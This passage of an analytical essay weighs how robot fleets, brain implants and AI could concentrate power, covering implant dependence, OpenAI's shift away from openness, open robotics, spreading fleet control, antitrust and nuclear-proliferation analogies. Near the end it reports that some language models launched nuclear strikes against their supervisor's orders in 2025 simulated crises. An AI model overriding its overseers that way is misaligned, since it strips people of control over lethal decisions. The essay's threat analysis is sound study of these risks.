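A simple model shows how much depends on the fourth step. If a fraction *p* of democracies becomes dictatorships each year and a fraction *q* of dictatorships becomes democracies, the long-run share of democracies is *q*/(*p* + *q*). With *p* at 0.5% and *q* at 1%, that share is two-thirds. If *q* falls to 0.1%, it is one-sixth, and if *q* falls to zero, eventually no democracies remain. Even then, the decline would be slow, with about 61% of the original democracies surviving the first century. Spreading BCIs among many governments would not prevent this outcome, because each dictatorship would need to control only its own people.

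Rafferty also thinks BCIs would be harder to keep from dictators than nuclear weapons, because BCIs need no rare material like enriched uranium and a government could buy a consumer product and copy it.

Step 2 requires far more than any existing implant can do. Rafferty relies partly on experiments from the 1960s, in which José Delgado used electrodes to provoke fear or calm aggression. They are evidence that stimulation can change emotions, but not that it can make someone love a ruling party. Punishing disloyal thoughts might be easier, because the device would only have to recognise the thought and then cause ordinary pain. It would still make many mistakes. Suppose 1% of 50 million people are plotting against the government, and the device correctly classifies 95% of both plotters and loyal citizens. It would catch 475,000 plotters and falsely accuse nearly 2.5 million loyal citizens.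 A dictator may not care about the innocent, but citizens who expect to be punished whether or not they are loyal have less reason to be loyal.

The surgery is less of an obstacle than it seems. Musk has said that an implant might eventually cost $1,000 to $2,000 and take ten minutes to insert, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. At that speed, 1,000 robots working day and night could operate on 50 million people in about a year. The implants alone would cost up to $100 billion. But a government able to force surgery on its whole population would already have most of the power it wanted, so implants would be more useful for keeping power than for seizing it.

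A ruler could also start with only the officers, police chiefs and senior officials that rulers depend on most. Implants in perhaps 10,000 of them might prevent a coup, and anyone who refused one would reveal their disloyalty. This version of Rafferty's argument is more plausible because it does not need mass surgery, but it still needs a device that can read loyalty.

The ruler would also have to control the engineers who run the system, because they could change the implants' software to free the officers or turn them against the ruler. Rafferty suggests that outsiders might free people with cyberattacks or with electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics. But a pulse would also disable hospital equipment and the implants of people who need them, and whoever launched a cyberattack might take control of the victims instead of freeing them.

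### Implants that lose their maker

The maker of a brain-computer interface could gain power over users, even without reading their thoughts or changing their feelings, if they could not easily replace the device and the maker could stop it or make it work worse. Medical implants already come close to meeting these conditions.

Second Sight, an American company, made a retinal implant called the Argus II that gave blind people crude vision. A camera on the user's glasses sent signals to electrodes in the eye, and the user saw patches of light and dark. More than 350 people had one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, but the company ran short of money and began phasing the device out in 2019. In March 2020 it announced that it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees, and it stopped offering upgrades, as Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients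 with Obsolete Implants* reports. Users could either keep an implant that nobody would repair or have it surgically removed. Barbara Campbell had used her implant for four years when it beeped and shut down as she changed trains in the New York subway, according to Science Friday.

A patient can also lose an implant that still works. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had a device that read her brain activity and warned her of seizures. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she had tried to buy it.

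These cases are good evidence that people can come to depend heavily on an implant, but neither company gained any power from that dependence. Second Sight was failing and wanted to leave the business. A rich company could do more with the same dependence, especially if its users included soldiers or officials instead of a few hundred blind patients. It could raise the price, demand more data or threaten to end support.

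Neuralink has power over people with its implants because it can change how well the implants work by updating their software. Soon after Arbaugh's operation, many of the threads pulled back from his brain tissue and the implant worked less well. The company restored his control by changing the decoding software, without another operation. Someone with the same authority to update the software could also make an implant work less well. This could disrupt most of the day for a heavy user, such as one participant, a medical student who uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day.

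The philosopher Anders Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asks what a company owes to people whose bodies include its products. A law could require makers to leave their software and designs with an independent organization, which would release them if support ended. That would have helped Second Sight's users, but a maker that quietly made an implant worse while still supporting it would be harder to catch.

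### Musk's case for merging with AI

Musk thinks implants would protect people from being left behind. He expects AI to become far faster than people, and our slow communication with machines to keep us from taking part in what it does. A faster connection would let people use AI almost as part of their own minds. If it were cheap and widespread, ordinary people would share in AI's abilities instead of leaving them to a few companies or to the machines. Altman has had a similar hope. According to Inc. Russia, he wrote in 2017 that a merger of humans and machines might be the best case for humanity's survival.

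Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that implants might reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million in five years. Going from 10 bits per second to a million takes nearly 17 doublings. The record rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to just over 10 in January 2026, which is fewer than one and a half doublings. More electrodes may speed up progress, but Musk had planned a 3,000-channel implant for 2026, and participants were still using the N1 model that November.

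A faster connection may not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving puzzles. They expected Musk's brain to communicate with a computer at about that rate, however many electrodes the implant had. An implant might still be useful if it could convey ideas that are hard to put into words, but nobody has shown that it can.

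Even if the technology worked, wide use would not necessarily spread power. Musk told Fridman that faster implants might open up new ways of interacting with other people, provided they had a Neuralink too. If implants work best with others of the same make, each new user gives others a reason to choose the same company, as happened with social networks. People might also feel forced to get an implant if their employers or armies came to expect it. Millions could then own their implants while one company controlled the software in all of them, as with household robots. If the company's owner also supplied the AI, as Musk does with Grok, he could influence both what people asked the AI to do and what it did for them.

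Competition among implant makers would protect users, but less than competition among phone companies does, because switching implants would require another brain operation. Users would be safer if they could choose the decoding software separately. Neuralink's decoder already runs outside the head, so a user could in principle switch to another company's program without surgery, but only if the implant were set up to send its signals to that program.

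## OpenAI's founding and the case for spreading the capability

Musk's hope that cheap implants would let ordinary people share in AI's abilities resembles an argument he and Altman made in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory. They argued that AI would be safer if a great many people had it. They were talking about software, but others have since made the same case for robots.

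### The argument of 2015

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Backers had committed $1 billion, and as a non-profit OpenAI did not have to earn money from its discoveries. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the same day, including the founders' wish that AI be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's own copy of the statement now leaves out the word "safely".

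The journalist Steven Levy asked both men whether free AI would also help a villain, whom he called Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, which lets humanity contain its villains, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have an "AI superpower".

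This argument holds only if the well-meaning majority has AI roughly as strong as the villain's, finds out what he is doing in time, and is able to stop him. If he owns armed robots, even a million honest people with kitchen robots would be little help.

### Two early critics

Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for years to be sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her work along the way, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch the AI on. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon that happens. Alexander also thought AI might go from cow-level to far beyond human intelligence within weeks, and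 that nobody might be able to control it afterwards, in which case it would hardly matter how many people had a copy.

Alexander also doubted the benefits of publishing AI research. Apple and Google had outcompeted Microsoft, despite fears that it would use Windows to take over the internet. He argued that a government would probably break up or regulate a company that it noticed becoming a quarter as powerful as itself. A private owner of AI could therefore take power only by becoming stronger than the army before anyone could respond, and if that were possible, publishing the research would help a malicious person do it. Alexander preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but he thought a corporate takeover would be far less bad than human extinction.

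His point about governments is stronger for robots than for software. A robot army would be hard to assemble in secret, but that offers no protection if the head of the government is the one assembling it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, accepted more of the founders' case. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he agreed that openness would make it less likely that one developer could monopolise advanced AI, but his main worry was that it would also make the race closer. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and still be ahead, but one with a two-week lead would fall behind a less careful competitor. The same applies to safety measures that make an AI slower.

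Bostrom also argued that if everyone had the same algorithms, computing power and data would decide who was powerful. Computing power costs money and governments can control some of it, so influence over the future would follow existing wealth and power more closely than if one laboratory made a secret breakthrough. This effect should be larger with robots, since free software would leave the advantage with whoever owned the factories and machines.

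Openness could also favour small groups, as a simple model in the paper shows. Suppose an AI needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A team of *n* people working for *y* years finds all of them with probability (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*. If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding each idea and a team of ten has a 63% chance. The team is then about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed if they must find five ideas, but less than seven times as likely if four of the five are already public. Bostrom concluded that openness might strengthen or weaken the established powers, depending on whether hardware or ideas were scarcer.

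Alexander has changed his mind about part of his objection because hardware has so far been scarce. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he wrote that he and other critics had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy run a leading laboratory. In fact, training the best models takes so much computing power that people can use a published model but cannot improve on it much. He puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, which anyone can download and run. He still expects criminals to misuse open models and governments to then ban them, but he doesn't want to campaign for a ban now, partly because he thinks open models might determine whether people enter the age of AI as free yeomen or as serfs.

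### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's leaders had doubts about openness almost from the start. Willison (2024) quotes part of a January 2016 email to Musk and Altman from Ilya Sutskever, the research director, apparently in answer to Alexander's essay. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed.

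OpenAI's founding statement talked about distributing AI itself. In a later mission page, written when it had 60 staff, OpenAI promised to spread the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence as widely as possible. The change matters a lot to anyone worried about power, because a company can stop handing out benefits more easily than it can take back a program that people have already copied.

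Musk offered to lead OpenAI and left the board in 2018 after the others turned him down, according to Fortune (2023). In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, which limited what investors could earn, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. That year it also held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months, citing possible misuse. It sold access to GPT-3 through a paid service instead of publishing it, and in 2023 it would not disclose the size of GPT-4 or how it had trained the model, citing competition and safety. It published two open models in 2025 and in July 2026 backed an industry letter supporting open models, but it keeps its strongest ones closed.

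Altman still worries that a handful of companies or people will control AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. He now proposes that society steer the technology, which is vaguer than the earlier idea of giving everyone a copy.

The founders' prediction was never properly tested, because OpenAI stopped publishing its best work before that work was powerful enough to matter. AI still spread as other companies caught up, but mostly among firms that could afford the computers. OpenAI's history is better evidence that an organisation can easily promise to share a technology while it is weak, then change its mind when sharing becomes expensive or looks dangerous.

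### Open-source robots

The best-known case for spreading control of robots comes from Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. In 2024 it started LeRobot, a free library of robot software, and in April 2025 it bought Pollen Robotics, a small French maker of humanoids. Hugging Face (2025) said it wanted people to start from open solutions instead of closed, remotely controlled hardware. Its products range from a 28-centimetre desktop robot for $299 to a $70,000 humanoid for laboratories, and a partner sells a simple arm for about $100.

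Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks it would be "quite a scary world" if one company controlled millions of robots in people's homes, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face warns that closed-source robots threaten user control*. Thomas Wolf, the chief scientist, told Kahn (2025), in *AI company Hugging Face buys humanoid robot company Pollen Robotics*, that open software is safer because more people can look for flaws and fix them. He cited the backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, but this example only partly supports his point. Kahn describes the dog's software as open source, and outsiders did find the flaw, but only after Unitree had sold dogs around the world.

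Hugging Face's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) addresses the worry that open robotics would also help people build weapons. It argues that publishing code does not give anyone a fleet, because motors, batteries and factories cannot be downloaded. The essay recommends putting controls at the physical step, as biosecurity researchers do when they screen orders for synthetic DNA instead of restricting what scientists may publish.

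This is a good answer to the fear of home-made robot armies. It also means that free code by itself does little to spread fleets, because the same people would still have the factories. But open software can spread update authority. If owners can read their robots' software, change it and install their own versions, the maker can no longer turn ten million household robots against them at once.

That only works if the robots accept software that the maker has not signed. Otherwise the owner of an "open" robot can read its code but not change it. Most people would presumably leave automatic updates on. If one owner in ten installed an independent version, a hostile update could still reach 90% of the robots, though the owners using the independent version might notice the change and warn everyone else.

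On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. A year earlier Delangue had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, and he has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", according to Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*. This time he approached Nvidia, according to the company's account in *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. But *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026) mentions that Nvidia could easily get around that promise by making models on the site run fastest on its own hardware.

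Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would put several layers of open robotics under one owner. Nvidia already makes GR00T, an open model for controlling humanoids, and publishes it through Hugging Face. Two months before the deal, it joined OpenAI in signing a letter that argued open models keep businesses from becoming locked into a single provider, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. Developers who disliked the new owner could keep the models they had downloaded and move to another site, a protection that customers of a closed robot don't have. But 18 million developers use Hugging Face largely because the other developers are there, so few may leave over a gradual change.

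### What spreading could do

Supporters of distribution see several ways it could protect people. One is resistance, since other fleet holders can fight or threaten a holder who tries to rule. This was Altman's answer to Dr. Evil, and it depends on the other holders acting together.

Another argument for spreading the capability is that users can leave. A firm that spied on its customers through their robots would lose them to a competitor, as long as they could switch without buying a new $30,000 machine. Ben Brooks, who thinks leading models should be open, calls the alternative "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the systems they depend on (Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*). But the ability to leave protects customers much better than it protects victims, since a man being arrested by a police robot cannot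 switch to another provider.

Abuses are also more likely to come out when many people understand the technology. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that safety comes from correcting errors rather than from secrecy, as in medicine and aviation. Konwinski also worries that scientists can increasingly reach the frontier of AI only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. Exposure helps only if someone can then act on it. For example, Ukraine's drone operators noticed the limits on Starshield within hours but still had to wait ten days for their connections.

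The last advantage of spreading control is that it leaves no single office worth seizing. If one official commands every robot in a country, a would-be tyrant who wins over, bribes, blackmails or hacks that official gets the whole fleet. The same effort yields only 1% of the fleet when a hundred people command equal shares. However, any of those hundred people might misuse their share.

### An illustration with a hundred holders

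Hypothetical numbers can illustrate Alexander's worry about the most careless person in the world. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of turning abusive, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one turns abusive is then 2% with one holder and about 87% with 100 holders (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

But each of the 100 holders has only a hundredth of the fleet, so the expected harm depends on how harm varies with the share of the fleet that someone abuses. Suppose abusing a share *s* causes 100*s*^*a* units of harm, so that abusing the whole fleet causes 100 units. If harms add up, the expected harm with *N* equal holders is 2 × *N*^(1 − *a*).

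| Equal holders | Chance of at least one abuser | Expected harm if it grows with the square of the share | Expected harm if it is proportional to the share | Expected harm if it grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.02 | 2 | 20 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.002 | 2 | 63 |

With 100 holders, expected harm falls a hundredfold on the square curve and rises tenfold on the square-root curve.

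The square curve fits crimes that require many robots at once. Holding a capital means closing all the bridges, because people can cross elsewhere if only one is blocked, and occupying a whole country takes far more robots. Assassination is closer to the square root, since a few robots could kill a president and another thousand would add little. So is sabotage, because an attacker hits the most vulnerable refinery or power station first. Spying on households is roughly proportional, as each robot sees one home.

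It is harder to say whether spreading control of robots protects against coups. Suppose a country has a million robots, divided equally among their holders, and it takes 1,000 to seize the parliament. With 100 holders, each would have 10,000 robots, enough to attempt it alone. There would have to be more than 1,000 holders before each had too few. But if one of the 100 seized the parliament, the other 99 could take it back if they chose to intervene. Spreading a fleet may therefore make it easier for someone to attempt a coup but harder for the winner to stay in power.

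The assumption that everyone has the same 2% chance is also questionable. A post that commands every robot would attract ambitious people and give its holder more to gain from abuse, so the sole holder's risk might be 10%. That would strengthen the case for spreading control, but on the square-root curve, the sole holder would have to be ten times as likely to abuse power as each of the hundred before the expected harms were equal. Comparing averages also means treating a hundred recoverable crimes as equal to one permanent dictatorship that does the same total harm, and many people would reasonably fear the dictatorship more.

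The weakest assumption is that the holders' risks are independent. If all 100 holders use robots from one maker, a disloyal maker, or a thief who steals its signing key, could take over the whole fleet at once. A 1% chance of that adds about 1 unit of expected harm on the square curve, however many holders there are. Expected harm is then about 3 units with a single holder and about 1.02 with 100, so it falls by two-thirds instead of a hundredfold, and adding a thousand more holders would hardly reduce it further. Adding a second maker would help more. If two unconnected makers each supplied half the robots, with the same 1% risk each, the expected harm from this kind of takeover would fall from 1 unit to 0.5.

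Shared software can also fail without anyone intending harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if important institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, they may all fail at once. Bostrom noted a decade earlier that open development could make this worse, because laboratories can reuse the same free code more easily than they can write their own. If every small robot maker built on one open model, they would all inherit its mistakes. But the model would not give anyone control over all their robots, and each maker could repair its own without asking permission. Open software therefore protects better against a disloyal maker than against a shared bug.

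### Why equal shares might not last

Suppose a country divided its robots equally. If some fleets later became larger, they would earn more, but control would become more concentrated only if they also grew by a larger percentage than the rest.

There are good reasons to think robot ownership would become concentrated. Say a robot costs $30,000 and earns its owner $10,000 a year after expenses. A family that owns one robot and lives on the $10,000 has nothing left to buy a second. A company with 10,000 robots earns $100 million, and can pay its owner $10 million and still buy 3,000 more robots. At 30% a year, its fleet grows tenfold in about nine years. Larger fleets also collect more training data, which improves their software, and large buyers get better prices on parts and loans.

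Even so, one holder could take a long time to own half of all the robots. If one of 100 holders with equal fleets grew its fleet by 30% a year and the rest grew theirs by 20%, it would need more than 57 years. If it doubled its fleet every year while the others grew theirs by 50%, it would need 16 years. Growth would also slow as robots filled the most profitable jobs.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI will strengthen this feedback between money and power. She told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that billionaires today cannot easily turn money into labour, because people have particular skills, refuse some kinds of work and are hard to manage in very large numbers. AI workers would have none of these limits, and their owner could copy them instantly. Robots take longer to copy than software, but software could design and manage the factories that make them. Hadshar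 mainly pictures rich organisations manipulating public opinion and making deals until elections no longer decide much, rather than using robot armies. Someone who held most of a country's robots could do that without arming them.

### Antitrust, public ownership and shares

Alexander expected the government to break up a company that became too powerful. American governments have sometimes done so, but slowly. The United States sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. The case against the telephone company AT&T began in late 1974, and the company split up at the start of 1984. A fleet that doubled every year would grow about 500-fold in those nine years.

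Authorities can act faster against a purchase because they can try to stop it before it closes. The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, which cites Reuters. The parties expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027. The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that is about three years old, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. That investigation may never lead to a lawsuit.

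A company that builds its own robots without buying other companies creates no merger to review. American antitrust law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product. It also covers competition rather than physical force, so a firm might legally own 30% of the country's robots even if they outnumbered the police. A limit on how many robots one person may command, or how many one company may update, would address the political danger more directly. The limit would have to cover more than ownership. After the Standard Oil break-up, John D. Rockefeller held shares in all 34 successor companies and became richer as their prices rose.

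Public ownership would stop private fortunes from growing into private armies, but if the state also commanded the robots, a single office would control them all, which distribution is supposed to prevent. A country could separate ownership from command. Norway's oil fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies and runs none of them. A similar fund could own robots and lease them to many cities, firms and cooperatives, each with its own dispatchers. Between countries, Hadshar prefers a body like Intelsat, the consortium that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. In her version, an international authority would give contracts to several competing AI developers instead of merging them into one project. That would preserve some competition, though the authority itself would become a tempting target for capture.

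Giving every citizen shares in the robots might not keep ownership widely spread. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly 150 million people vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply because they needed the money or doubted that the vouchers were worth anything, and managers and financiers ended up with much of the property. Alaska avoided this problem by keeping its oil fund publicly owned and paying residents a yearly dividend, so they have no shares to sell.

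A dividend would give people an income if robots took their jobs, and strike funds and opposition parties need members who can afford to contribute. It would not let people command the robots, just as Tesla's shareholders cannot command Optimus. Hadshar worries about a future in which most people live on handouts at the whim of a small elite. A legal right to a dividend is better than a handout, but only while a court can enforce it against whoever commands the robots.

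## Nuclear weapons: the analogy and its limits

No court can enforce a judgment against a country with nuclear weapons, yet no country has used one in war since 1945. Some supporters of spreading robot fleets take this as evidence that armed rivals can restrain one another without a court, and argue that several robot powers would deter one another as nuclear powers do. People who want to keep fleets scarce draw the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. They argue that nobody should spread robot armies, just as nobody would give a warhead to every company and household.

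Both arguments could be right about nuclear weapons, since a few cautious governments might deter one another even though a million owners would be a disaster. Whether either applies to robots depends on what a bomb can and cannot do for whoever controls it.

### Four years with one nuclear power

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but this monopoly was not enough to let it rule the world. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States and its allies defeated the blockade by flying in supplies.

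One reason is that the Americans had few bombs (about 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948) and only some 30 bombers able to carry them. But more bombs would not have solved the main problem. Political scientist Scott Sagan's *More Will Be Worse* quotes NSC-68, a secret American policy paper of April 1950. NSC-68 predicted that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia afterwards. It also warned that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant and that allies would object. The United States had more bombs by then than at any time during its monopoly, so the military argument against attacking was presumably even stronger before 1949.

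Some people wanted to use America's nuclear advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann called for preventive war while Truman was president. In 1953 and 1954 the US Air War College drew up a plan that came close to a claim to rule. American aircraft would take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. President Eisenhower rejected preventive war, partly because he could not see what would come next. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he asked a group of officers in June 1954. He pictured a starving wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications.

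A robot fleet might be an answer to Eisenhower's question, because robots could patrol the streets, run the railways and guard the grain stores while leaving the city and its inhabitants intact. The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that being able to destroy a country does not make it possible to govern it, but that gives little reason to think a monopoly of capable robots would be equally harmless. The outcome also depended on who held the monopoly. Sagan thinks that without Truman's and Eisenhower's moral and political objections, the generals' narrower military case for preventive war might have prevailed.

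### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

The best-known defence of spreading nuclear weapons comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a slow increase in the number of nuclear states might make war less likely.

1. No world government protects states, so each must protect itself. It can use defence, which makes an attack fail, or deterrence, which leaves it open to attack but threatens the attacker with unbearable punishment.
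2. Countries often start conventional wars because they misjudge who will win, and because they expect to survive even if they lose.
3. Nuclear weapons make that mistake less likely. A leader does not need to know whether a war would cost two cities or ten to see that it is not worth fighting.
4. Retaliation does not have to be certain. An attacker only has to believe that a few warheads might survive and that the victim might fire them.
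5. Small and poor countries can meet that standard, because warheads are easy to hide and move. Such a country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies.
6. New nuclear states would therefore deter attacks much as the old ones do, and there would be fewer wars.

Waltz did not assume that rulers would be wise. He pointed out that even Idi Amin, the violent dictator of Uganda, stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. If a ruler was truly reckless, Waltz relied partly on the people around him not to obey. Early in 1945 Hitler apparently ordered his forces to begin gas warfare, and nobody responded. "One man alone does not make war," Waltz wrote. A ruler with enough robots might be able to make war alone, so robots could remove the human refusal that part of Waltz's reassurance depends on.

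He also set three conditions: part of a nuclear force must look able to survive an attack, its owner must not have to fire early on what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to set off the weapons by accident or without permission. He thought it fortunate that the weapons spread slowly. He counted seven countries that had them after 35 years, and after 81 years there are nine. China alone already has far more than nine makers of humanoid robots.

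Waltz accepted that weapons that make attacks more effective and blackmail more convincing raise the chance of war, and raise it further as more countries get them. *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990) makes explicit that his argument that nuclear weapons promote peace depends on how they differ from conventional arms. Robots that can invade and occupy territory are conventional arms in this sense.

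### Sagan's reply

Waltz and Sagan later put their opposing views into one book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan's main objection was that organisations handle a state's weapons, and their members follow routines, compete for budgets and protect their careers, so the state does not act as a single sensible person would. A country can therefore fail to keep its weapons safe even when it has every reason to do so. Sagan tested this idea against each of Waltz's conditions, using mostly American examples because he expected less professional armed forces to do worse.

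He began with the dangerous period when one country has the bomb and its rival is still building one. He argued that officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do, because their training makes them think war is likely sooner or later and because managing the peace is somebody else's job. In the early 1960s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it feasible to attack China's nuclear sites, and American officials asked whether Moscow would take part or at least tolerate it. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared a similar strike. Civilian leaders stopped both attacks. But in 1965 Pakistan's military-controlled government attacked India before an expected Indian military build-up was complete.

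Armed forces have also been bad at making their weapons hard to destroy. In the 1950s American bomber commanders planned to respond to a crisis by moving their aircraft to overseas bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have caught them on the ground. Civilian analysts at RAND had to bypass those commanders to get the plan changed. In June 1967 Egypt flew defensive patrols at dawn, when it thought an Israeli attack most likely, and always ended them at 7:30. The Israelis attacked at 7:45, while the pilots were at breakfast, and practically destroyed the Egyptian air force. A robot fleet that recharges at the same hour every night would also be vulnerable at a predictable time.

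Accidents worried Sagan most. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles to allow launch without authorisation, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. A few days later, American air defence officers heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The warning came from a test tape that a radar operator had loaded, and the officers realised it was false only when no explosion occurred. Safety measures could also add danger. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling above a radar base in Greenland so that, if the base went silent, the crew could check whether it was under attack or had only lost its connection. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had gone off, headquarters would have seen what looked like confirmation of a Soviet strike.

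A robot fleet can go wrong more often than a nuclear arsenal, because it works every day and its software keeps changing, though a mistake would rarely destroy a city. The worst accident might be one that looked deliberate. If a faulty update made thousands of one country's robots walk out of their buildings in another country, the host government would have little time to decide whether it was under attack. Software may also be no less likely than a human officer to escalate a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that some language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders in simulated crises run in 2025. This is limited evidence, since those models are now old and a real war could differ from a simulation.

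The absence of nuclear war does not settle the argument between Waltz and Sagan. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate a "completely unfair fight because Sagan has to be right just once". At least two countries have had the bomb since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since then, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, which would have given a 2% chance of avoiding war for that long, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1% from no risk.

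### Counting pairs of countries

A simple model reconciles the fear of new nuclear states with the hope that they will deter one another. *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation* (Bueno de Mesquita and Riker, 1982) assumes that a conflict may become nuclear if only one side has the weapons, but probably won't if both do, because each fears retaliation. In this model, as more countries get the bomb, the chance that a conflict between two countries becomes nuclear first rises, then falls to zero once every country has it.

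Counting pairs shows why. If *n* of *N* countries have nuclear weapons, the share of pairs in which only one side has them is 2*n*(*N* − *n*)/(*N*(*N* − 1)). With ten countries, that share is 20% when one is armed, 56% when five are armed and zero when all ten are. The United Nations has 193 members, nine of them with nuclear weapons, so the share today is about 9%. It would rise to about 50% with 96 nuclear states, and would not fall below today's level until more than 184 countries had the bomb. So even under the model's assumptions, general proliferation would make matters worse for a very long time. This arithmetic treats every pair of countries as equally likely to fight. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker favoured giving the bomb only to countries that already faced a nuclear enemy, which would make the most dangerous pairs safe without creating many new dangerous ones.

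Researchers have used statistics to test whether nuclear weapons prevent wars, with conflicting results. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of countries and found that two nuclear states were far less likely to go to war with each other, while pairs with only one nuclear state had more conflict. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disputed this in 2015. Earlier estimates implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, which is implausible given how few cases there are. Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found no significant reduction in war between two nuclear states. They did find more low-level conflict when only one side had nuclear weapons, apparently because countries take on wider interests after acquiring them. The nine nuclear states form only 36 pairs, most of which have no dispute serious enough to cause a war, so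 no method can give very certain results.

Both sides of the debate can cite South Asia. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Sagan asked in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* whether the tests would stabilize the region or lead to nuclear war. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and the two countries fought for more than two months near the town of Kargil. The war did not become nuclear, and India kept its forces on its side of the line, but nuclear weapons evidently had not prevented the fighting.

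According to the stability–instability paradox, countries with a secure ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons will feel freer to fight conventional wars. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) traces this idea to the British writer Basil Liddell Hart in 1956. During the Cold War, American strategists feared that the Soviet Union would invade western Europe for this reason. If robots count as conventional weapons, nuclear deterrence might make wars between robot fleets more common, particularly because governments would lose machines instead of soldiers.

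The model ends well because it assumes that two armed sides will not use their weapons on each other. That assumption also does not seem to hold for robots. Russia and Ukraine both have enormous numbers of drones and use them on each other every day.

### Destroying a town and policing it

In *An Argument for the Regulation of LAWS Development*, an essay for a student club at Ohio State University, Moore explains why a dictator would prefer robots to warheads. The essay, which is about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), sorts weapons by how much harm a few people can do with them and how precisely those people can choose the victims.

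| | Little destruction possible with few people | Great destruction possible with few people |
|---|---|---|
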